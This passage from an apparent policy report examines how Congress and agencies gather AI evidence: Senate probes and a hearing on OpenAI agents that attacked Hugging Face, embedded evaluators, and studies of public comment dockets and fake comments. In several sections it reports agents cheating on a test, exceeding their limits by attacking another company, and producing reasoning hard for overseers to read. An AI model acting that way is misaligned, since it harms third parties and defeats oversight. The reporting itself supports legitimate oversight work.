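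*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, made a similar complaint about the investigators' limited visibility. He also accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*. This doesn't contradict METR's statement about redactions, because that statement covered only METR's own report and Hawley's complaint was about OpenAI's. His letter also drew on public warnings by AI researchers, including one who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Congressional staff had no better way to check that estimate than the ones senators heard in 2023.

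OpenAI's spokesperson responded to Hawley and Van Hollen by pointing to the report the company had already published, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Only Van Hollen asked for federal cybersecurity agencies to be given access, which would have let them assess the models' risks themselves. Hawley's inquiry carried some legal weight because federal law on false statements covers inquiries that a committee or subcommittee authorises. The law probably doesn't cover letters that members send on their own, like Casar's.

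### One private hour

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who had proposed a pause in advanced AI development, invited his colleagues to a one-hour private briefing on 16 September. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) names the three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI; Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group; and Cotra from the METR investigation. No one from an AI company was due to speak, whereas the companies had dominated the opening forum in 2023.

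Cotra was the only speaker who had studied OpenAI's transcripts, and she had already published the findings with her colleagues. She had also written a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, in which she made clear that she was not speaking for her employer. She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, which is a very different kind of claim from a count of messages. Because the meeting was private, outsiders cannot tell whether the senators noticed the difference.

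Meeting behind closed doors protected little in this case, since the facts were public, but it may have encouraged senators to ask basic questions. Tegmark came away thinking that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, and he called for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US drug regulator (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

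### The hearing of 30 September

In August, several members of Congress called for public hearings, but the Senate was in recess until 14 September and House members were campaigning for the midterm elections. On 4 September, Irwin could find no committee planning a hearing. Hawley's subcommittee held one on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's deadline for sending him records.

Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined to appear. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, names five witnesses: Chris Painter, president of METR, which tests AI models; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos.

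Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that about 1,200 of them joined the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The last three figures match METR's report, but the investigators wrote there that OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents. The two launch figures may refer to different sets of tests. Both the testimony and the report are public, so anyone can see the mismatch and ask METR about it.

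A staffer who had read METR's report in August would have learned few new facts about the breach from Painter. But his testimony put those facts on the congressional record, and he explained that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of a more ambitious effort by the agents to cheat on their test. He also asked for more public disclosure of frontier models' capabilities and of incidents involving them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

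He could not have explained why OpenAI let the tests continue after the alerts in June and July, or when its managers learned about the German website, because METR had not been able to study either question. Congress could have asked Altman in public, and perhaps under oath. At another 2026 hearing on AI security, the chair of a House subcommittee swore in all the witnesses before they spoke, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

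Senator Ruben Gallego asked another witness, Hobbhahn, how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, because researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English. Gaudette testified about a failed attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which the attacker had used AI. Dragos works for the operators of such systems, so it can tell Congress about a case like this even if no AI developer does. Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public.

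Two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, feared that safeguards might give China the lead if it did not adopt similar limits. Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. People whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had listed the China argument among the ways industry sets the agenda, but in this discussion it came up with nobody from industry present.

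In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You (2023) studied 74,082 congressional committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. They found that some types of witness bring more analytical information than others (roughly, evidence about a problem or a policy's effects, as opposed to opinion or personal experience), and that partisan considerations affect how much committees turn to outsiders and whom they choose. The study examines the kind of information witnesses provide, not whether that information is accurate.

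The September panel was strong on evidence from outside the companies, most of which leaned towards more oversight. This suited the chairman, as Hawley and Blumenthal had a bill to make the Energy Department test advanced AI. Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, which his own organisation carries out. The developer chose not to take part.

Two weeks before the hearing, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no AI safety bill with enough support to reach a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could police themselves, and President Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax". METR's findings had been public for almost three weeks by then, but they had not settled the disagreement over whether the government should act at all.

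### Evaluators with a desk at the company

After the summer, both leading companies gave evaluators longer access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff members would have access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

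In mid-November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR had six days on site and OpenAI could cut almost anything not yet public. Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside a large bank year-round. The comparison is somewhat generous, because bank examiners work for a regulator, have a legal right to see the books, and are not chosen by the bank, while evaluators are at an AI company because the company agreed to have them.

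METR's next report on Anthropic, published on 20 October, did include criticism. In it, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

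METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator who read only the published report would therefore have formed too favourable an impression, and only an outsider with access could have corrected it. Legislators still have to take METR's word for this, because the examples remain private. The conclusion also depends on how capable the models were in July, and will not hold for long if they keep improving at the present rate.

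### When secrecy is justified

Publishing some findings would do obvious harm. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, medical records and military messages, and told the US government about them. In a joint statement on 5 December the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings, that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat. But replacing an encryption method across the world's computers can take years, and until that is done a published attack would help thieves more than legislators.

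The National Security Agency asked the companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report that the news site Digg summarised in December. The companies announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. If she is right, secrecy only allows time for repairs before others make the same discoveries.

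Without needing the mathematics, legislators should know which systems are exposed, how long repairs will take, who has seen the findings and whether an independent cryptographer has confirmed them. A committee could hear this in a closed session with cleared staff. It should also get a second opinion from someone outside the National Security Agency. The agency breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may want a weakness to stay secret for longer.

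Most of what Congress asked OpenAI for, such as a count of past incidents or the date on which managers learned about the German website, could not help anyone mount an attack. The logs are a harder case, since they might reveal unfixed security flaws or research that a rival could copy. Even then, the company can show them to Congress without publishing them. In 2025 Senator Hawley demanded documents about chatbots and children from several technology companies, and told them that they could agree on confidentiality terms with his staff for proprietary material (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Confidentiality is seldom a good reason to withhold a document from a committee, even when it justifies withholding it from the public.

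### What a subpoena adds

OpenAI chose which questions to answer in its reply to the House members. A subpoena leaves the recipient much less choice. Congress can use it to obtain internal messages that staff wrote before anyone expected an inquiry, which are usually better evidence than a statement lawyers drafted afterwards. Getting the information can still take longer than a frontier model stays in use, because the recipient can negotiate over the subpoena's scope or dispute it in court, and if a witness refuses to comply, Congress has to sue or vote to hold them in contempt.

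Other authorities used these powers during the summer and autumn. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation into the incident, according to Axios. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

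A private lawsuit can also force a company to disclose information. The day before the Senate hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". If the case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to hand over relevant records.

These inquiries may not give legislators the information they need. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it will ask whether a company misled its customers but may have no reason to ask what test would have caught the problem earlier. It must keep most of the documents it collects confidential, but the law allows it to give them to a congressional committee that requests them, as long as it notifies the company that supplied them.

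## The AI Action Plan docket, 2025, and what AI dockets contain

In early 2025 the White House opened a docket where anyone could comment on its new AI policy, and more than 10,000 people and organisations replied. For the 2023 forums and the 2026 letters, by contrast, members of Congress chose whom to ask.

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order giving his staff 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a small White House office that controls no other agency's budget, led the work. On 6 February it published a request for information together with the National Science Foundation and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research.

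Commenters had 37 days, until 15 March. Mintz (2025) reported that OSTP had received 8,755 comments and had not yet released them, so at first outsiders could read only those that commenters had published themselves. On 24 April OSTP released 10,068 comments. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, staff had removed duplicates and off-topic submissions and had tried to remove proprietary information. Neither source explains why the total was higher than in March.

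The 28-page plan came out on 23 July and recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies. The recommendations are not legally binding, but the three executive orders that the White House issued at the same time do bind agencies.

### Who wrote, and what they asked for

IAPP counted about 755 comments from companies, non-profits, universities, professional bodies, and state and local governments, or 7.5 per cent of the total. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of whom were worried about AI developers infringing copyright when training models.

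Other AI consultations have drawn a different mix of respondents. *Lost in Translation (2025)*, which compares three countries, found that in Australia 36 per cent were individuals and 24 per cent were firms. It attributes the differences between countries to how each government publicised and designed its consultation, and to what worried people there. The number of people who raise a subject in a docket therefore depends partly on who heard about the consultation.

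Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the comments closely and had a Google language model sort all 10,068. The model set aside 485 as vague or off-topic, including "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" After some corrections by hand, the rest were 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". The civil society group includes individuals, campaigners, universities, trade associations and companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo, so we can learn little about any one of these from the group's size.

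The model also assigned each comment one or two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In a trial, an OpenAI model assigned the same outlook in about 85 per cent of cases. Two models can make the same mistake, so the close reading is better evidence of what people wanted. In 463 of the civil society comments, the model found no valid second outlook. Most of these offered few proposals and expressed deep distrust of AI, and some called for a halt to its development.

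The large companies wanted the United States to lead in AI and the government to help with data centres and electricity. OpenAI, Google and Meta also asked for federal preemption, meaning federal rules that override state laws. They disagreed about safety and openness:

- Anthropic wrote that, if there is evidence of critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them. It also wanted to keep the government's AI Safety Institute and to tighten export controls.
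- IBM preferred voluntary assessments of high-risk systems.
- Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI and leave developers alone until there was evidence of harm.
- Meta opposed export limits on models that anyone can download, while Anthropic wanted limits on certain models.

Among the campaign groups, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for enforceable audits of biased systems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted the public to be able to comment on the AI tools that government agencies use.

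The passages that Carvão and colleagues quote are mostly requests and arguments. Some contain figures, such as Anthropic's projection that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts of power by 2027, but an outsider could not check that figure from the comment. OSTP had asked for "priority actions", which helps explain why commenters sent few test results or incident records.

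### Which requests the plan matched

IAPP compared the organisations' comments with the plan. Many of the organisations had asked for AI education and retraining, more electricity for data centres, and cooperation between government, industry and universities, and the plan promised all three. The plan also gave a large role to NIST, the federal standards agency. Many commenters had praised NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

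The plan did not address three of the most common requests: guidance on copyright, a national privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. Almost all the individuals had written about copyright. On other subjects, the plan went further than most organisations had asked. It treated "woke AI" as a major priority, for example, though only a few organisations had prioritised it.

The plan also directed agencies with AI funding to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to fund that state. IAPP lists this among the administration's own ideas because it was not a main theme of the 755 comments, but it serves much the same purpose as the preemption that OpenAI, Google and Meta had requested. A provision can therefore look like the government's idea or industry's, depending on whose comments one compares it with.

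### Why a match does not prove influence

Companies that asked for fewer rules in their comments were asking for what the administration already intended. The executive order aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and the plan was meant to spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome" requirements.

Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, discussed the comments in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a Statecraft interview published after he left OSTP. He said that many had helped and some were extremely useful, singling out specific, practical comments that had brought him up to speed on electricity for data centres. Dairy farmers' groups gave him a perspective he would never have considered, but he did not find enough to justify a section on agriculture. He said most of the research behind the plan dated from before he joined the White House.

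On the podcast *Scaling Laws (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025)*, Ball said that OSTP had turned down many great ideas from the public to keep the plan short. He finished the first draft by the end of April or early May. In the Statecraft interview he estimated that the late-April version was about 75 per cent similar to the final one.

Those dates mean that OSTP had drafted most of the plan by the time the public could read the comments. If a company had made a misleading claim in March, a rival or an independent researcher would have had almost no time to correct it. IFP, a think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations from all 10,068 comments into a searchable database, but it could start only after the April release.

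One person spending five minutes on each comment would have needed about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to sort them all by hand. Ball estimated that OSTP had 25 or 30 people in total when he left.

Ideas could also reach him in other ways. He spent two and a half months revising the draft with agencies, and he heard from many people, including some he had known in high school. The comment from CDT (2025), the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, carries a notice that the government may reuse its contents without attribution, so the plan could include sentences from it without citing it.

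A researcher could show that a comment changed the plan only with a proposal too specific to have come from elsewhere, and drafts from before and after OSTP read the comment. Ball's remark about electricity is the closest thing to proof, and it concerns technical detail more than the plan's direction. The omission of copyright doesn't show that OSTP ignored the comments either. When Trump launched the plan, he argued that copyright enforcement should not inhibit innovation, so the administration probably knew what the individual commenters wanted and disagreed.

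### From 13,698 comments to 2,664

The Action Plan docket is one of many on AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studies the evidence that commenters cite in AI dockets. The researchers searched the *Federal Register* for eight terms, such as "frontier model" and "large language model", and got 208 results. From these they picked 40 dockets, run by ten agencies, that were mainly about AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. Where agencies had not published comments, the researchers requested them under freedom-of-information law.

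Then they filtered the comments.

| Step | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 13,698 | 100% |
| Dropped as shorter than two pages | 10,452 | 76.3% |
| Remaining | 3,246 | 23.7% |
| Dropped for other reasons | 582 | 4.2% |
| Analysed | 2,664 | 19.4% |

The other reasons were that a file contained little readable text, was an extra attachment, or was a copy or near-copy from an organised mass comment campaign. For example, an animator and a small-business owner filed near-identical comments accusing OpenAI and Google of wanting special treatment under copyright law.

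The filter suits a study of citations, because short comments seldom have any. But it mostly removes comments from individuals, who wrote at least 8,327 of the 10,452 short ones. The study's findings on individuals therefore describe only the minority who wrote two pages or more.

Length is also a poor guide to whether a comment contains a useful fact. The filter would drop a 100-word comment from a nurse reporting that a chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose. It would also drop a spreadsheet of test results or a screenshot of a model's answer, because neither contains much extractable text. A legislator looking for incidents should search the discarded comments too.

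The Action Plan docket probably supplied most of the comments in the collection. If the researchers included all 10,068 of its comments, it accounts for almost three-quarters of the 13,698 total, and the other 39 dockets averaged about 93 comments each. One of the paper's main statistical models covers only 26 of the 40 dockets, perhaps because filtering removed every comment from the rest.

### How the researchers counted the evidence

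Four of the researchers marked up the same six comments to test whether they agreed on what counted as a citation. They agreed substantially on where each citation began and ended, and completely on its type. They then marked up 101 more comments to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Google language model that extracted citations from the whole collection. About 80 per cent of the links the model returned were correct, and it found 82 per cent of those that people had marked. The counts are therefore approximate, but accurate enough to show large differences between groups.

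The researchers sorted 26,540 citations by type. Of these, 54 per cent led to websites, 20 per cent to research articles, 19 per cent to government material and 6 per cent to laws and legal cases. For references that simple rules could not classify, they used another language model, Claude Opus 5, and kept only its high-confidence answers. They checked 623 of these answers by hand, and 620 were right. The study doesn't record what the websites contained, so a laboratory's technical report and an anonymous blog post could fall into the same category.

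### Who cites what

Businesses filed 709 of the 2,664 analysed comments, more than any other group, but cited less than every other group except individuals. The table gives the expected number of citations in a comment of typical length, calculated from the ratios that Tran and colleagues report.

| Commenter | Citations per typical comment | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
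| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations | 6.7 | About the same |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

The true ratio for research cited by government bodies could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14. Trade associations cited laws about three times as often as the firms they represent. A company may be leaving the legal argument to its association, so staff who want industry's full case should read both submissions.

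Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, made up 42 per cent of the research citations, and the groups did not differ reliably in this share. About 44 per cent of the preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication, and some recent ones may still do so. Because the field changes within months, a ban on preprints would leave legislators with old evidence. They can accept a preprint and ask another specialist to read it.

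More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of the 3,817 self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Contrary to Tran and colleagues' expectation, businesses did not cite themselves the most.

When only research papers are counted, universities cited themselves most, in 40 per cent of cases compared with 16 per cent for businesses. The paper's discussion says that businesses cite their own research most often, but its figures show otherwise. Citing a colleague in another department counts as self-citation, and a large university employs thousands of researchers.

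When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was in preprints, compared with 39 per cent for universities. This finding is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers treat it as a lead for further work. Legislators still have reason to notice when a company cites its own preprint, since it is possible that no one outside the company has examined the paper.

### Do comments cause information capture?

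Tran and colleagues doubt that comments alone cause the information capture that Wagner described. In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than universities and civil society groups did, and the sources businesses cited were mainly websites. The researchers think any risk comes from the few organisations, of several kinds, that repeatedly promote their own work. They also point out that industry has a large advantage in other channels, such as lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

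They describe businesses as "issue advocates", who argue for one policy, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who keep more options open by bringing in varied sources. But they did not record which policies a comment supported or why it cited a source, and a campaign group can cite 30 papers that all support the same policy.

Counting citations also misses evidence that has no published source. A company reporting a test of its own unreleased model may have nothing to cite, and the study would count the test as no evidence. For frontier AI, this is the information legislators most need, and the study doesn't measure how much of it the comments contain. It does show that businesses are not overwhelming agencies with references.

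Wagner was also writing about binding rules, which commenters can challenge in court. If agencies start writing such rules for frontier AI, companies may file much longer and more technical comments than they do now.

### Whether agencies change their rules

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader study of 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026, on every kind of regulation. The Federal Communications Commission received 30.6 million of them, including many campaign letters and fake comments. To limit the effect of campaigns, the researchers grouped near-identical comments and analysed one from each group.

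A language model classified about 30 per cent of all comments, and nearly one in ten of those from individuals, as showing specialised knowledge. The standard was fairly low, since addressing a specific provision or citing a statute counted. Even so, the result contradicts the common belief that the public mostly sends in complaints.

To see whether comments mattered, the researchers matched them with the text of proposed and final rules. When an agency modified a provision, it took wording directly from 11 per cent of the comments on that provision and dealt with the substance of another 12 per cent in its own words. When it added a new provision, the figures were 26 and 32 per cent.

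Those rates cover only comments on provisions that changed or were new, and most comments fall outside that group. Where the researchers could compare a proposal with the final rule, agencies had kept 49 per cent of provisions unchanged, dropped 43 per cent and modified 8 per cent. A language model assigned the labels, and people who checked a sample of its "direct" matches confirmed 80 per cent of them. Shared wording has the same weakness as a match with the Action Plan, because an official may have seen the phrase elsewhere first.

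Spangher and colleagues read their data as support for Wagner. Industry made economic arguments in 63 per cent of its claims, and law firms made legal arguments in 67 per cent of theirs. Agencies are obliged to deal with both kinds. Individuals spread their claims over many subjects. Tran and colleagues came to a different view because they counted sources instead of types of argument. Neither paper shows that industry wins more often.

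Tran and colleagues summarise a group of studies, including *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, as finding that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Research from 1998 and 2002, which used much less data, had found little sign of a business advantage.

An agency that discusses a comment has not necessarily acted on it. *Hearing, Not Heeding* (Love, 2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials acknowledge objections to protect the rule in court while keeping their own policy.

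A long list of industry comments in a final rule is therefore weak evidence of capture. Nor does it show that the comments were useless, since an official may have read an objection carefully and found it wrong. In a survey also cited by Tran and colleagues, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

### What a legislator can take from an agency's docket

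The comments are more useful to legislators than the plan the White House made from them, because the plan was likely to leave out requests that only Congress can grant. OSTP designed the plan around steps that agencies could take under existing law and budgets. A comprehensive privacy law or a binding duty to test frontier models would need an act of Congress.

The raw comments were also available sooner. OSTP released them 77 days after it published its questions, while the plan took 167 days.

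The comments put companies' positions on record. Staff drafting a testing requirement can show other developers Anthropic's comment and ask whether they agree, or compare what a company wrote in March 2025 with what its lobbyists say now. They can also find witnesses who may not have been among the well-known people senators invited in 2023, such as whoever wrote the comments on electricity that Ball found so useful.

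The 9,000 comments on copyright show that many people cared enough to write, and that artists had probably organised well, but they do not measure public opinion. A committee that wants to know how many voters share the commenters' view needs to survey a random sample of voters.

The docket is weakest on what frontier models can do and how they fail. OSTP didn't ask for those facts, and it tried to remove proprietary information before releasing the comments. CDT wrote that its comment contained nothing confidential. A company with unpublished test results had little reason to send them. To get such information, a committee would have to ask for particular results and incidents, either itself or through an agency, and let companies answer confidentially.

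## Fake and machine-written comments: the FCC's 2017 docket and after

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone and internet companies, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, over 2,000 times as many as the White House later received on the AI Action Plan. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of the FCC comments were fake, sent under invented names or the names of real people who had not agreed to it.

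Since then, language models have made such comments cheaper to write, and agencies have started using language models to read them.

### Who sent the fake comments

James traced most of the fake comments to two sources. The figures below come from summaries of her report, The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* and Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

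| Source | Fake comments | Position on repeal | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign paid for by internet providers | 8.5 million | For | Mostly real people's |
| One college student in California | 7.7 million | Against | Invented |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against | Fake |
| Total | 17.8 million | | |

Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on outside firms for its campaign, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). That is about 50 cents for each fake comment. The work went to lead generators, marketing firms that collect and sell people's contact details. They were supposed to find people willing to sign a comment, but many used names they had collected or bought earlier, and one copied details stolen in a data breach (Federalist Society's *Deceased Commenters and Other Problems*).

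Three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, filed more than 5.3 million of the fake comments. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) reported that they settled with James for more than $4.4 million, which works out to about 83 cents a comment. More companies paid penalties in May 2023, which Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticized as too light.

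The internet providers faced no penalty. James had no proof that they knew directly of the fraud (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021). She did not find that they had broken New York law, though she wrote that their conduct "raises serious concerns" (Law&Crime). An organisation that wants large numbers of comments can therefore hire a contractor, avoid asking where the names come from, and leave the contractor with most of the legal risk.

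Because the FCC published the comments, outsiders could spot duplicates and ask the supposed senders whether they had written them. Reporters were investigating millions of the comments by 2019, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. But establishing who had paid whom took a law enforcement office with subpoena powers. James's report came out more than three years after the FCC had repealed the rules.

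### Two opposite majorities

Analysts who filtered the docket reached opposite conclusions about what the public wanted. Stanford University researchers set aside the bulk campaigns and read 1,000 of the remaining comments by hand, and all but three opposed the repeal (Education Week (2018)). A study commissioned by Broadband for America removed comments classed as fake or unverifiable and found that 69.9 per cent of the rest supported repeal, according to Next TV's *BFA Study*.

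The industry study identified 7.75 million comments from made-up email domains, close to the number James later attributed to the student. Fake comments under real people's names are much harder to detect, and James attributed 8.5 million of them to the campaign that the study's sponsor had paid for. The Stanford figure is better evidence of what people who wrote their own comments thought, but neither figure is an estimate of public opinion.

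Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov, the site that many agencies use for their dockets, without writing fake comments. Anyone who attached a file could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the docket's count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test on a Bureau of Land Management docket in which the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a White House proposal about federal grants, but only 164,654 were posted.

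The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September but did not correct the old totals. An aviation safety order for one aircraft model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Such a gap can also have an innocent cause, since the Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

Large dockets are becoming more common. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, found that published comments on proposed rules averaged about 46,000 a year between 2000 and 2007, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. A small number of dockets with organised campaigns account for most of the growth.

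### What the FCC could still use

Legislators might also read a docket for facts and arguments, and fake comments did much less damage to that use. In *Do fake online comments pose a threat to regulatory policymaking?*, Handan-Nader (2022) used a search algorithm and a language model to compare the comments with those the FCC cited in its decision. Fake comments outnumbered the others three to one, but the FCC still cited much of the relevant information. Handan-Nader concludes that the fakes did not stop officials from finding specialised information, but may have misled them about how many people had mobilised on each side.

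The FCC, unusually, cited individual comments by number, and Handan-Nader recovered about 1,200 matches between comments and the agency's responses. Spangher and colleagues later used their own matching system on the docket and found about nine times as many responses, because the FCC had often answered a group of commenters without naming them. A missing citation therefore doesn't show that officials ignored an argument, and Love found with other agencies that a citation doesn't show they acted on it.

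The FCC found the useful comments as it always had, through interest groups. That works when the people with the facts belong to organisations officials already know. A small internet provider with no trade association was less likely to be noticed, and we can't tell from the study how many such comments the FCC missed. In a docket on frontier AI, officials would notice a comment from OpenAI or METR more readily than one from a nurse who had seen a chatbot fail.

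### The campaign against Southern California's heater rules

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, rejected rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The board voted seven to five against the rules after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments.

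Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Matt Klink hired CiviClick to generate the comments. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. He later said in a sponsored article that the emails had made "a massive difference in turning the tide."

The district's staff noticed that several messages under different names had come from the same CiviClick address. They wrote to 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two had sent the comments and three knew nothing about them. The district acknowledged that five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were fake.

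Whether AI wrote the comments is also unproven. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) refers to at least 20,000 AI-generated comments, and CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, confirms that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages but denies having used AI in this campaign. A Sierra Club campaigner doubts the denial and wants an investigation. California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general for one in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

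The number of comments seems to have mattered more to this board than to the FCC. Many members mentioned worried citizens in explaining their votes, and one who voted no said that some constituents were "ready to run him out of town" (Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026)). The gas utility and its allies had also persuaded mayors and other local officials to oppose the rules, so the emails don't explain the whole result. The risk of being misled by fake comments is greater for a legislator than for a career official, because a legislator has good reason to care how many constituents are angry.

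In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named as senders of emails against air-quality rules told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent them. The group behind that campaign had used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI features. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails in favour of a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named in them had not written them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. By June 2026 Bloomberg was reporting that energy projects and environmental rules often attracted large numbers of comments written with AI or other automated tools, and that some agencies were considering ways to screen them (Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026)).

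### What language models write when asked to comment

Spangher and colleagues tested how closely AI-written comments resemble human ones. For each of the 558 real dockets in their benchmark, DOCKETBench, they gave language models the proposed rule, asked how it should change, and had another model check whether human commenters on that docket had made the same points.

Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' points matched one that a person had made, but 65 to 82 per cent of their styles and types of argument also appeared in human comments. An official who tries to spot machine-written comments by their style will therefore miss many of them.

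The models also agreed with some groups more than others. Where a model and a human commenter addressed the same issue, most of the models agreed most often with government commenters, in up to 68 per cent of cases, and least often with labour unions, in as few as 26 per cent. GPT-5 was an exception, agreeing most with industry. About three-quarters of the unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6 per cent of the models'. When told to write as a union, a model usually made more points and changed its position, but it kept using procedural and economic arguments.

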